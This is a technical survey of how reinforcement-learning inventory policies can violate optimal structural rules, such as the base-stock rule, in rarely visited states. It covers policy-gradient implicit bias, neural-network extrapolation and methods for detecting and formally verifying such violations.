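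*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) shows that the freedom that allows B exists even in policies that are only matrices, which are far less flexible than a policy that can pick any order at any stock. The controller multiplies the state, a list of numbers, by a matrix K to get its action, and the cost is the sum of the squared distances of the state from zero. Actions add nothing to the cost, so the best controller brings the state to zero in one step. Suppose the state has two coordinates and every training run starts on the first axis. Training then determines how K responds along the first axis but not along the second. Infinitely many matrices therefore have the lowest possible training cost, and they differ arbitrarily in what they do from other starting states. The best matrix is unique if the starting states span the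 whole space and actions add to the cost. Otherwise, the training algorithm's own tendencies, known as its implicit bias, determine which of the best matrices it learns.

### Long-run average reward

Many inventory and queueing studies maximise the gain, which is the average reward per period over an endless run. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) states and proves a version of the lemma for this case. The weights are the long-run shares of time spent in each state, so the starting states also have zero weight unless the policy keeps returning to them. In the shop, stocks of 0 and 1 can occur on the first morning but never again, so their weight falls from 0.17% to zero.

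Mistakes that a policy eventually stops making do not affect its long-run average. Suppose policy C follows the base-stock rule up to a stock of 5 and orders one unit at any higher stock. Average demand is 1.5 units a day, so a shop that starts with 12 still sells down to 5, but in about 15 days instead of five. From then on, C behaves like A. Its long-run average is the best possible from every starting state, although it violates the base-stock rule at every stock above 5. The Amazon test, which discarded the first 20 periods of each run, comes close to this criterion.

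C can be optimal without contradicting the theorem because the structural proofs cover only policies that take a best action in the Bellman equation in every state, and C does not. Such policies always have the best gain, but *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) points out that a policy with the best gain need not take a best action in every state, and that this distinction matters only for average reward.

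A stricter criterion can rule C out. A policy's bias is the total reward it earns above or below its long-run average before settling down, and C has a lower bias than A from a stock of 12. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents a training method that maximises the gain first, then uses the bias to choose among policies with equal gain. The bias is the first in an infinite series of tie-breakers. A policy that is optimal on the gain and every tie-breaker is called Blackwell optimal, and *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) notes that one always exists. Standard training for average reward uses none of these tie-breakers.

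### Visits in the policy gradient

The same weights govern the steps by which training improves a policy. A policy gradient method moves each parameter in the direction that raises the return. Take the simplest case, a table with a separate score θ(s, a) for each action in each state, where higher scores make an action more likely. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the derivative for the usual softmax version of such a table:

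∂V(ρ)/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a).

Here π(a|s) is the current probability of the action and A(s, a) is its advantage under the current policy. At a stock of 12, the factor d(s) is zero, so the scores there keep their initial values. If those values favour an order of 4, the trained policy will order 4. In a neural network, states share weights, so training on other states would still shift the order at 12.

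Low weights can be almost as bad as zero weights, and training can create them. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the agent at first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, its share of time in the second falls as low as one in ten million. The average reward then plateaus for a long time, because further improvement depends on learning what to do in the state the agent has almost stopped visiting.

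The natural policy gradient is less prone to this weakness. It rescales each step by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for a softmax table, this cancels d(s), so a rarely visited state improves as quickly as a common one. The result assumes exact advantages. In practice the algorithm has to estimate them from runs, so it still needs visits. The analysis also leaves out states that no run can reach.

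### The distribution mismatch coefficient

A designer who wants a policy to work from some set of starting states doesn't have to train from the same set. Let ρ be the starts that matter in use and μ the starts in training. Agarwal and colleagues measure the fit between the two by the distribution mismatch coefficient,

D = maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s),

where d*(s) is the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from ρ. D is large if an optimal policy spends much of its time in a state where training rarely starts, and infinite if training never starts there.

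They use it to bound how far a policy can be from optimal once training has nearly stopped improving it:

V*(ρ) − V(ρ) ≤ D/(1 − γ) × (the largest improvement that the gradient still indicates).

This version of the bound applies to a table that stores the action probabilities directly. Without a factor like D, a small gradient would not be evidence of a good policy, because the gradient is also small when the policy seldom reaches the states where it could improve. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent moving at random through a corridor of 50 states needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the only reward, and any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero until it does.

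Suppose the shop will open with 12 units in real use. If training starts only with stocks from 0 to 5, then μ(12) is zero and D is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. If training starts are instead spread evenly over stocks from 0 to 20, each stock has a probability of 1/21. Under the optimal policy, the shop soon sells its excess and then spends just under a quarter of its time at each stock from 2 to 5, which makes D about 5. Agarwal and colleagues' limit on the number of training steps grows with the square of D.

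Kakade and Langford warn that when the policy cannot represent every possible rule, the best available policy for broad starts may do poorly from the starts that matter. They suggest mixing the two kinds of starts, or using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. Experiments are needed to determine how much broader starts help neural networks.

A low coefficient D guarantees a good return but not the right structure. If the shop both trains and operates from stocks of 0 to 5, D is about 1.5, close to its minimum of 1. Under the theory, these are excellent training starts, and B passes with a gap of zero. To rule B out, training has to start from stocks above 10, which the optimal policy would never reach by itself.

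### Four sources of a violation

When one of the policies in the lemma is optimal, each state adds to the other policy's loss how often that other policy visits the state, multiplied by how much worse its action there is than the best one. A violation can survive training because either factor is zero or very small. For the shop, this gives four cases with different remedies.

- The policy never visits the state. B's order at a stock of 12 is an example. Longer training from the same starts does not correct it, but new starting states can.

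- The policy visits the state too rarely. If one training run in a million starts with 12 units, B is no longer optimal, but its expected cost per run rises by only about 2.6 cents on a total of some $260. A training set of 100,000 runs would probably not include a single such start. More frequent starts at high stocks would make the mistake visible.

- Two actions are nearly tied. Suppose a waiting customer costs $14.90 instead of $9. Ordering up to 5 is still best, but ordering up to 6 costs only 0.6 cents a day more. A policy that orders up to 5 when it has 2 units and up to 6 when it has 3 orders 3 units both times, which violates the base-stock rule in the middle of the visited range. On any one day, the extra unit either costs $1 or saves $14.90. It takes about 380,000 days of demand before the standard error of the average is as small as the true difference. A smaller sample can favour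 the wrong level by accident, which is a form of overfitting, and broader starts do nothing about it.

- The theorem does not apply to the problem that the policy was trained on. The violating action may then be the best one, as with the sudden drop in orders when each delivery carries a fixed charge. The end of a training run can have a similar effect. In their instant-delivery problem, Maggiar and colleagues credit the shop with the purchase cost of whatever stock remains after the last period. Without this credit, leftover stock would be worthless at the end, and smaller orders would be right in the final periods. The remedy here is to use a different theorem, or to change the training problem to fit the old one.

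Telling these cases apart requires counting visits to the state and estimating how much reward the action loses. The cases can also overlap, since a near-tie in a rarely visited state has little effect on training for both reasons.

### When violations in unvisited states are harmless

Maggiar and colleagues accept, for their own experiments, that it seems pointless to worry about what a policy would do in states that never occur. By the lemma, a set of violations does not reduce reward exactly when the policy, in actual use, never enters the states where they occur. Whether it enters them depends on the starting states, on how the environment behaves in use, and on whether anyone overrides the policy's actions. Zero visits in training are enough only if all of these stay within what training allowed.

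Small departures from that condition can be cheap or ruinous, depending on where the bad action leads. Suppose a supplier's error delivers 12 extra units about once in 10,000 days. Under A, each error costs about $50 in storage, or half a cent a day on average. C takes longer to clear the excess, but it recovers. Under B, stock grows without end after the first error, and the long-run average cost has no upper limit. Once the error is possible, B's weight on stocks above 10 rises from exactly zero to 100% in the long run. A low probability of entering a state is therefore reassuring only if the policy can also leave that state.

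The objection also assumes that the policy is already optimal from its starting states. During training, a mistake in an unvisited state can prevent a mistake in a visited state from being corrected. Bhandari and Russo describe a row of states in which the agent starts at the left end. The cost per period is 1 there, 2 in any state along the way, and 0 at the right end. Over a long enough horizon, the agent should always move right. Consider a policy that always moves left. A single step to the right costs more than staying and gains nothing, because the policy would turn back at the next state. Turning back is the real mistake, but the policy never visits that state, so the gradient there is zero. They show that this policy is a local minimum of the cost, where gradient training can get stuck. B has no such effect in the shop, because its orders in the visited states are already right.

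Maggiar and colleagues give two reasons why structure still matters to a company. First, a growing retailer's costs, demand and supply chain change over time, so the policy meets states that are less and less like those in its training data. Second, the people who approve policies will hesitate to adopt one that orders more when there is more stock. The second reason holds even if the policy never enters such states, because managers may judge it by what it would do there.

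## What a neural network does in states it was not trained on

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on stocks between 0 and 80 units also changes the quantity it orders at a stock of 300. That quantity depends on the shapes the network's function can take far from its training data, and on which of many equally good sets of weights the training algorithm reaches.

### Straight lines beyond the data

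Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is linear except for a bend where the sum crosses zero. A network with finitely many units has finitely many bends along any line through its input space, and beyond the last bend its output changes linearly.

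Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the last bend in a ReLU network's output usually lies close to the edge of the training data, though it could in principle lie far outside. They trained ReLU networks on several curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, moving away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero). The R² was above 0.99 in every case. For very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, they also proved that the slope at a distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. Such networks therefore fail to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they can extrapolate linear functions well.

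### When a straight line keeps a monotone rule

A straight line is monotone, so an order that is rising or falling at the edge of the data continues in the same direction beyond it.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves an exact version for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Many such networks pass through every data point, and the theorem describes those with the smallest weights. Beyond the data, these networks continue the line through the last two points indefinitely. Between data points, their slope stays within the range of slopes of the neighbouring segments. So if the order never rises from one data point to the next as stock increases, it never rises with stock anywhere, inside or outside the data.

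Suppose the base-stock level is 100 and training has fixed the orders at two stock levels at the edge of the data:

| Last two orders fixed by training | Slope at the edge | Network's output at a stock of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at a stock of 60, 20 at a stock of 80 | −1 | −200 |
| 0 at a stock of 100, 0 at a stock of 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at a stock of 100, 2 at a stock of 120 | +0.1 | 20 |

The last two rows differ by an error of two units at a stock level the shop rarely has, so the error has almost no effect in training. At a stock level of 300, it has grown to 20 units. If the same error were in the middle of the data, it would not extend past the neighbouring data points.

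The first row gives the right order only if the shop's software turns negative outputs into zero. The base-stock rule, max(100 − s, 0), bends at s = 100, and the software has to supply this bend because it doesn't appear in the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that networks that extrapolate well generally do so because the designer has built the task's bends into the architecture or the inputs, leaving the network to learn only the straight parts. In monotone networks, the designer similarly builds in the direction of the slope.

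Hanin does not prove that gradient training finds the network with the smallest weights. The theorem also assumes that the correct outputs are given, but a reinforcement learning algorithm has to infer good orders from rewards, so it can more easily make an error of two units at the edge.

### Several stock variables

When a network has several inputs, its slope can be right in one direction and wrong in another. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network trained on enough data recovers a linear function everywhere if the data lie in every direction from the origin. In their tests, errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or inputs were restricted to one sign.

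Stock on hand and stock on order are never negative, so raw inventory data always miss some directions from the origin. Subtracting the average from each input can put the origin in the middle of the data, but that does not help if an input hardly varies. If yesterday's order was 50 units in almost every training state, the data show how today's order should respond to units on the shelf, but not how it should respond to yesterday's order. The network's slope in that direction could have either sign. This may partly explain why the Amazon networks went wrong with two or more stock variables but not with one, although Maggiar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

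### Networks that level off

Networks with layer normalisation can level off outside the training data instead of continuing in a straight line. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer so that their average and spread stay fixed. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted small ReLU networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. The plain networks continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while networks with one normalised layer soon levelled off. They also prove that if a very wide network with such a layer is trained until it stops improving, its expected output stays within a fixed limit for all inputs.

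Levelling off prevents absurdly large orders, but it can still break the base-stock rule. If training covers stocks up to 80, where the right order is 20, a network might level off at 15 units and still order that many at a stock of 300. The policy would be monotone, but it would be wrong at every stock above 100, where the right order is zero.

Image and text models show a different pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on eight datasets moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. If an ordering network did the same, its order would fall to zero as stock rose and then climb back towards the average daily order, which would clearly violate the optimal structure. However, these experiments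 are probably a poor match for an overstocked shop. Their inputs were unfamiliar because of noise, rotation or a change of style, and the accompanying theory covers only inputs of limited size. A stock of 300 is unfamiliar because the number is large, which is the case Ziomek and colleagues tested.

Straight-line extrapolation causes a further problem for algorithms that learn the value Q(s, a) and pick the action with the highest estimate, because a sloping line is highest at one end. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this on recorded data from simulated robots. On four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum size, whereas the actions with the highest estimated value averaged 95% to 99%. Layer normalisation barely changed this. A shop that chose its orders this way might order nothing or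 the largest amount allowed, even at a familiar stock level, because the order is also an input to the network and is unfamiliar.

### Which of the best policies does training reach?

Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs elsewhere. Their guarantee of bounded outputs therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture. It holds because gradient training, from the usual random initial weights, has an implicit bias that keeps it from reaching those networks.

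Razin and colleagues work out this bias for their matrix controllers, trained by policy gradient on a standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. With D coordinates in the state x and an action u = Kx, the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x.

The matrix A describes how the state changes without any action, and B describes the effect of the action. Each run lasts H steps, and the cost is again the sum of the squared lengths of the states. Training begins with K = 0. A matrix K has the lowest possible training cost exactly when (A + BK)x = 0 for every starting state x used in training.

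To compare these matrices, Razin and colleagues take test states of length 1 at right angles to all the training starts and to one another. They use two measures of extrapolation:

- The optimality measure is the average squared length of (A + BK)x over the test states, or how far the state still is from zero after one step.
- The cost measure is the extra cost of whole runs from the test states, compared with the lowest possible cost.

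Each measure is divided by the score of a baseline controller that acts perfectly from the initial states used in training and does nothing in the test directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

### An example with two axes

In this example, the state has two coordinates, B is the identity matrix, and every run starts at (1, 0) and lasts two steps. The entry k₁₂ of K sets how strongly the second coordinate affects the control of the first, and k₂₁ sets how strongly the first affects the control of the second.

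Suppose first that A swaps the two coordinates. Before any training, a run goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back to (1, 0), so it visits the second axis although it never starts there. The other two entries of K stay at zero, and the cost is

1 + (1 + k₂₁)² + (1 + k₂₁)²(1 + k₁₂)².

At K = 0, the derivative is 4 for k₂₁ and 2 for k₁₂. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1/4 changes k₂₁ to −1 and k₁₂ to −1/2. From (1, 0), the controller now reaches zero in one step, which is optimal. From (0, 1), it reaches (1/2, 0) and then zero. Both measures are 1/4 of the baseline's, so training from (1, 0) has also corrected much of the error from (0, 1).

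Once k₂₁ reaches −1, training does not correct the remaining error in k₁₂, because the last two terms of the cost are zero whatever k₁₂ is. Runs no longer reach the second axis, and training stops. With very small steps, k₂₁ still goes to −1, but k₁₂ only gets to about −0.25, which leaves 57% of the baseline's optimality measure instead of 25%. Both controllers have the lowest possible training cost.

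Now suppose A is the identity, so a state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. The run stays on the first axis throughout training. Training corrects the control there, but the derivatives with respect to k₁₂ and k₂₂, the entries that act on the second coordinate, are zero at every step. From (0, 1), the final controller applies no control, and both ratios are 1.

### No, nearly perfect and partial extrapolation

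Razin and colleagues prove three results. The first generalises the identity example. Each gradient step changes K only along states from that step's runs, so the controller applies no control in states orthogonal to all those seen in training, however long training lasts. In their identity system, the controller therefore does not extrapolate from any set of training starts.

The second result extends the swap to D axes. The system moves the state from each axis to the next and from the last back to the first, and all runs start on the first axis. If H is a multiple of D, a suitable learning rate leaves at most

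4(D − 1)²/(H + D)²

of the baseline's score on either measure. With two axes, this is 1/4 for runs of two steps and under 1% for runs of 20. Extrapolation becomes perfect only as H goes to infinity, although other weightings of the coordinates in the cost can make it perfect for a finite H.

Among the controllers that do best in training, the one with the smallest weights is the baseline, which does not extrapolate at all. Policy gradient moves away from it because of the later states in each run. Its implicit bias therefore differs from that of gradient descent in linear regression, which finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights when started from zero.

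The third result concerns systems whose matrix A has random entries. A single gradient step improves the expected optimality measure, but with five coordinates and runs of five steps, the theorem guarantees an improvement of only about one part in 65 billion, even at the largest learning rate it allows. Experiments of that size show much larger improvements. After full training, controllers for the random systems extrapolated substantially but not perfectly, and often less well than those for the shifting system. Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate. Lengthening the runs to eight steps helped, but the researchers could not train reliably on much longer runs.

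*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) points out that the untrained network determines the first states from which an agent learns. If a network that places a shop's orders starts by ordering far too much, early runs will pass through high stock levels, and training will reduce the orders there. Once the policy is good, runs no longer reach those levels, and the correction may be left unfinished. In a deep network, later training on ordinary stock levels could also undo the correction, because the network uses the same weights for all states.

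### Pendulums and quadcopters

Razin and colleagues then trained ReLU networks to control two nonlinear systems. In the first, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright, to an angle of 3.14 radians, and hold it there. Training used only two starting angles, 2.64 and 3.64, half a radian on either side of the target. An untrained network applies almost no force, so in early runs the pendulum falls through lower positions. For comparison, they trained a second network to do well from the same two starts and badly from others.

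| Starting angle, not used in training | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 4.71 | 5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final angle, ordinary training | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Final angle, comparison network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6.27 | 6.28 |

Ordinary training produced a controller that worked even from a starting angle of 0, where the pendulum hangs down. The comparison network left the pendulum hanging in all five cases. A network of this size can therefore fit the starting states used in training and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training did not produce one that did.

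The quadcopter, a small drone with a 12-dimensional state, gave more mixed results. Its target height was 1, and training started from seven positions at heights between 0.75 and 1.25. From five new positions at a height of 0.5, it finished at heights of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 0.88 and 0.50. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation as near-perfect, but in the run that finished at 0.50, the drone was tilted and falling fast at the end. In a further experiment, all five runs started at a height of 0.25 and ended with the drone losing height.

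The linear theory does not explain another test as easily. Razin and colleagues trained a drone controller from positions up to 0.5 to the side of the target, then started the drone as far as 1.25 to the side. It finished within 0.15 of the target horizontally and within 0.1 of the target height. An uncontrolled drone falls but does not drift sideways, so there was no obvious reason for early training runs to reach those positions. The researchers conclude that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration than whether a run passes through a state.

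All these tests measure whether the controller reaches its target. They don't check the shape of the policy, so a controller could pass even if its forces rise and fall irregularly from state to state.

### Flat solutions in economic models

Economists have found cases where neural networks give good solutions outside their training data even though nothing in the training required it. *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance* (Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 2024) studies a standard growth model in which an economy divides its output between consumption and investment in capital. Two kinds of path satisfy the equations that link one period to the next. Capital levels off at about 2 on the optimal path, while on the other it climbs to at least ten times that level and consumption shrinks to nothing. Economists normally exclude the second path with an extra rule about the infinite future,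 the transversality condition.

The researchers left this condition out. They trained a network with about 40,000 parameters to satisfy the remaining equations in periods 0 to 29, and repeated this from 100 random sets of initial weights. The network learned the optimal path, and its median error in capital stayed below 0.1% when they continued the path to period 50. They also trained a policy, which gives the next period's capital for any current level, on 16 levels between 0.8 and 2.5. It followed the optimal path with small errors from a starting level of 0.4, which is below the training range.

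Their explanation is that training favours flat functions, and the wrong path is much steeper. In *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics*, Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues (2024) report the same behaviour for networks and kernel methods, an older technique that predicts from similarity to the data, and note that it can be proved for kernel methods.

The same bias can also pick the wrong solution. When Kahou and colleagues made the network represent consumption instead of the next period's capital, it consistently found the path on which capital explodes. Consumption on that path shrinks towards zero, so the wrong function is no longer steeper than the right one. The training error did not reveal the mistake, because the network satisfied the equations at least as accurately as it had when representing capital.

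The choice of output could matter just as much when a network manages a shop's stock. Suppose the base-stock level is 100, training covers stocks from 0 to 80, and the network's output stays constant above that range. If the network outputs the level to order up to, that level stays at 100, and the shop correctly orders nothing at a stock of 300. If it outputs the order quantity, the shop still orders 20 units at a stock of 300, because that was the right order at 80.

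Part of the flatness in the economic models may come from the networks' tanh units, which level off for large inputs, whereas ReLU units continue in a straight line. However, Kahou and colleagues report that their results are not very sensitive to the network's design. They also trained on known equations at points they had chosen, so their training avoided the problem of a policy that stops visiting states it still has to learn about.

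### From linear controllers to deep policies

The linear theory explains how training can correct a policy's actions in states where no run starts, and why the correction may be only partial. Its exact predictions depend on assumptions that deep policies do not meet. A linear controller whose weights start at zero outputs no action in state directions absent from training. A deep network usually outputs some action there because training on other states has changed the weights they share, but the theory cannot predict whether that action is correct.

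The training method also matters. Razin and colleagues assume that the gradient is calculated exactly through a known system, much as DirectBackprop does for the Amazon networks. They leave the more common case, where an algorithm estimates the gradient from sampled runs, for future work.

Q-learning, another common method, does not simply descend a cost, because it moves its estimate of a state's value towards a target that contains its own estimate for the next state, and treats that target as fixed. *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (2024) shows that a lowest point of the usual error can become a saddle point under these updates, so training can move away from it. The paper's theory covers only two parameters, so it cannot predict the orders that a deep Q-network would place at a stock of 300.

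## How violations are found and measured

A tester who has the trained network can compute its action in any state, so they don't have to wait for a violation to occur in operation. However, there are usually far too many states to check them all, so the result depends on which ones the tester chooses.

### Slices and contour plots

The simplest method is to vary one or two state variables, hold the others fixed and plot the policy's action. It needs only the network and a theorem about the shape of the optimal policy. Maggiar and colleagues found the violations in the Amazon policies this way. If the plot also marks the states visited in training, it shows roughly whether a violation lies among them.

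A plot of two stock variables with 100 levels each takes 10,000 queries. A full grid over five stock variables would take ten billion for one product with one demand history. One can instead plot each of the ten pairs of variables, but each plot holds the other three variables fixed, and a fault may appear at only some of their values.

Marks for visited states also become less reliable. Suppose a plot sets the last three orders to zero, but the shop visited a state where they were 50, 40 and 60 units. That state isn't on the plot, and marking it by its other two coordinates would make an unvisited region look visited. Demand histories cause the same problem even with two stock variables, because the plot assumes one fixed history while the history changes throughout the run that supplies the marks.

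Checking one variable at a time around a state can miss violations that appear only when several variables change together. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case in a network that predicts whether a person will reoffend. Increases in four of its 13 inputs, such as the number of earlier convictions, should only raise the predicted risk. For one person, the prediction followed this rule when each of the four inputs was varied separately, but lowering several of them together raised the predicted risk.

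The same can happen with orders. Suppose a policy orders 10 units when the shop has nothing, 8 when it has one unit on the shelf, 8 when it has one unit on the way, and 12 when it has both. The order falls along both slices through the empty state, as it should. The fault appears only on slices that include the state with both units, where the order rises from 8 to 12. If the order never rises along any slice, it also never rises when several stocks increase together, but a few plots cannot cover every slice.

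### The violation measure

To measure violations with a number, the tester writes the structural property as an inequality g ≤ 0 on the policy's derivatives. For an order q and stock variables y⁰, y¹ and so on, with higher numbers for more recent orders, the main inequalities are:

- g = ∂q/∂yⁱ, if the order must never rise with stock
- g = −1 − ∂q/∂yⁱ, if one more unit of stock must never cut the order by more than one unit
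- g = ∂q/∂yⁱ − ∂q/∂yʲ with i > j, if the order must respond at least as strongly to more recently ordered units.

The quantity max(0, g) is zero where the policy satisfies the inequality, and equals the size of the violation elsewhere. Maggiar and colleagues square it and average it over states x drawn from a distribution μ:

C = E[max(0, g(x))²], with x drawn from μ.

The measure leaves the choice of μ open and also serves as a penalty in training. Its derivatives take little computation because deep learning software already calculates them for training.

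Squaring gives large violations extra weight. A policy whose order rises by 0.1 units per unit of stock everywhere scores 0.01, and so does one whose order rises by a full unit in 1% of states and is correct elsewhere. Reporting the share of states with a violation as well distinguishes these cases. Alif and Afrin (2026) use this share in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* and ignore wrong slopes smaller than 0.0001. They study classifiers for tasks such as credit scoring, not reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same.

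Derivatives don't work for a policy that orders whole units or chooses between a few actions, because its action stays constant and then jumps. The tester can instead count ordered pairs of states that break the rule. Suppose a policy places these orders:

| Stock | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The order should never rise with stock, but it rises between 15 and 20, so one of the four adjacent pairs fails and the violation rate is 25%. The same policy can get a different rate if the tester changes the weighting or the range. If the shop's stock never exceeds 15 in operation and the tester weights each pair by how often the shop visits both of its states, the failing pair has no weight and the rate is zero. If the tester instead extends the range to 40, and the policy orders nothing at 25, 30, 35 and 40, one of eight pairs fails and the rate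 is 12.5%.

The count also depends on which pairs are compared and how they are weighted. Comparing all ten pairs of the original five stock levels, not just neighbours, gives two failures, because the order at 20 is also higher than the order at 10. Weighting each pair only by visits to its lower state would count the failure between 15 and 20 whenever the shop's stock is at 15.

The two states in a pair must also differ only in the variable under test. A shop might order 80 units when it holds 40 after a week of heavy demand, and 20 units when it holds 30 after a quiet week. The order is higher where the stock is higher, but this is not a violation, because demand also differed. Alif and Afrin prove that even a strictly monotone function can fail on almost half of random pairs that differ in every input. In their experiments, networks that were monotone by design scored no better on this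 test than unconstrained ones. The same mistake is easy to make when plotting recorded orders against stock.

### Visited states or the whole range?

Alif and Afrin measure violations over the data, over uniform samples from the full range of every input, and over a range that leaves out the most extreme 1% at each end. They write that "none of these is 'the' right measure", because the right choice depends on where people will use the model. Uniform sampling weights extreme inputs heavily, and on this measure their unconstrained classifiers violated the rules on 7% to 87% of the input range.

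A low rate over visited states limits the rate elsewhere only if the visits reach everywhere. Let r be the largest ratio, over all states, of a state's probability under uniform sampling to its probability under visits. Alif and Afrin show that

uniform violation rate ≤ r × violation rate over visits.

Uniform sampling over the five stock levels in the example picks 20 units with probability 1/5. If the shop has 20 units on only one morning in 1,000, r is at least 200. A policy that is wrong only at 20 units then has a violation rate of 0.1% over visits and 20% over uniform samples. If the shop never has 20 units, r is infinite and the bound gives no information. r is the same kind of ratio as the distribution mismatch coefficient, which compares an optimal policy's visits with the training starts.

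Uniform samples also limit how common violations can be. If N random states contain no violation, then with 95% confidence violations cover at most about 3/N of the range, or 0.15% for 2,000 states. The states have to be new, because a network trained to satisfy the structure at certain points may satisfy it only there.

With many variables, even a violation rate of 0.15% can be too high. Suppose a shop has five stock variables, the tester samples each between 0 and 500, and in normal operation each stays between 0 and 100. The normal region then makes up (1/5)⁵, or about 0.03%, of the whole range. A sample of 2,000 states would contain fewer than one from this region on average, so the policy could break the rule in every state that the shop normally visits and still pass. Sampling only visited states would miss violations elsewhere, so a tester who wants to know about both regions has to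 report a separate rate for each.

### Proof over a whole region

For some networks, a computer can prove that a region contains no violations. Liu and colleagues do this for ReLU networks, in which each unit is either on or off. With one hidden layer, the network's slope is the sum of the slopes of the units that are on, so the computer has to find the worst slope among all combinations of on and off units that can occur in the region.

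A network with two units shows how this works:

q(s) = max(100 − s, 0) + 0.1 × max(s − 120, 0).

The first unit is on below a stock of 100 and contributes a slope of −1. The second is on above 120 and contributes +0.1. For stocks between 0 and 110, the highest slope is 0, which proves that the order never rises as stock increases in this range. For stocks between 0 and 300, the highest slope is +0.1, so the proof fails and the solver returns a stock above 120 as a counterexample.

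With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Liu and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these problems can rule out many combinations at once. On a 48-core computer, checking a network with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds. They consider exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 integer variables, but a solver stopped early may already have a bound good enough for a proof.

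For deeper networks, the method splits the network into two-layer blocks and checks each one. If every block is increasing, so is the network, but a network can also be increasing when some of its blocks are not. For example, two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing network, which the check would reject. Failing the block-by-block check is therefore not evidence of a violation.

The Amazon networks may be small enough for such a proof. For a fixed demand history, stock affects only the last two hidden layers, which have 64 units in total. These units use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so the tester would first have to enclose each function's curve between straight line segments. Each proof would cover only one demand history unless the tester also let the history vary.

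### Proof that the policy never reaches a violation

Other tools examine the network together with a model of its environment. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, which proves properties of learned controllers for communication networks. The original whiRL uses bounded model checking. This method links k copies of the system, one per step, and checks whether a bad state can occur within k steps of the starting states (*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, 2024).

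That does not show what happens after k steps. Version 2.0 adds k-induction, which also requires a proof that k good steps in a row are always followed by another good step. Policy B in the small shop is an easy case. It restocks to 5, so a morning with at most 5 units is always followed by another such morning. B goes wrong only at stocks above 10, which a shop that starts with at most 5 units never reaches.

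Such a proof shows when a violation is harmless, but only for the environment in the model. If the model allows a supplier to deliver 12 extra units by mistake, the stock can reach 17 and the proof no longer holds.

A proof also depends on a correct translation of the property into mathematics. One of whiRL's test cases is a controller that decides how fast a computer sends data. When delays are short and no data are being lost, it should not keep its rate constant or lower it forever. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that an error in whiRL's results came from encoding a property incorrectly, and whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. Formulas for measuring violations can contain similar mistakes. The first two inequalities in Maggiar and colleagues' printed formulas have the wrong sign, so a program that followed them literally would penalise a policy for ordering less when stock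 is higher. Their code was probably correct, because their retrained policies had better shapes.

### Metamorphic testing

The methods described so far require a theorem about actions. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique, is used when nobody knows the right output for a given input but people know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, a test can check that a policy never orders more when it has more stock. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) notes that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

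Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, apply the idea to results instead of actions. If one state is easier than another, a good policy should do at least as well from the easier one. On a highway, for example, removing a car ahead makes the situation easier, because a driver can make the same decisions as before and still avoid a crash. Write P(s) for the probability that the tested policy fails from state s, and P*(s) for the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If t is easier than s but the policy fails more often from t, then

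P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t).

The policy therefore fails more often from t than it has to, and the tester has proved this without knowing the best policy.

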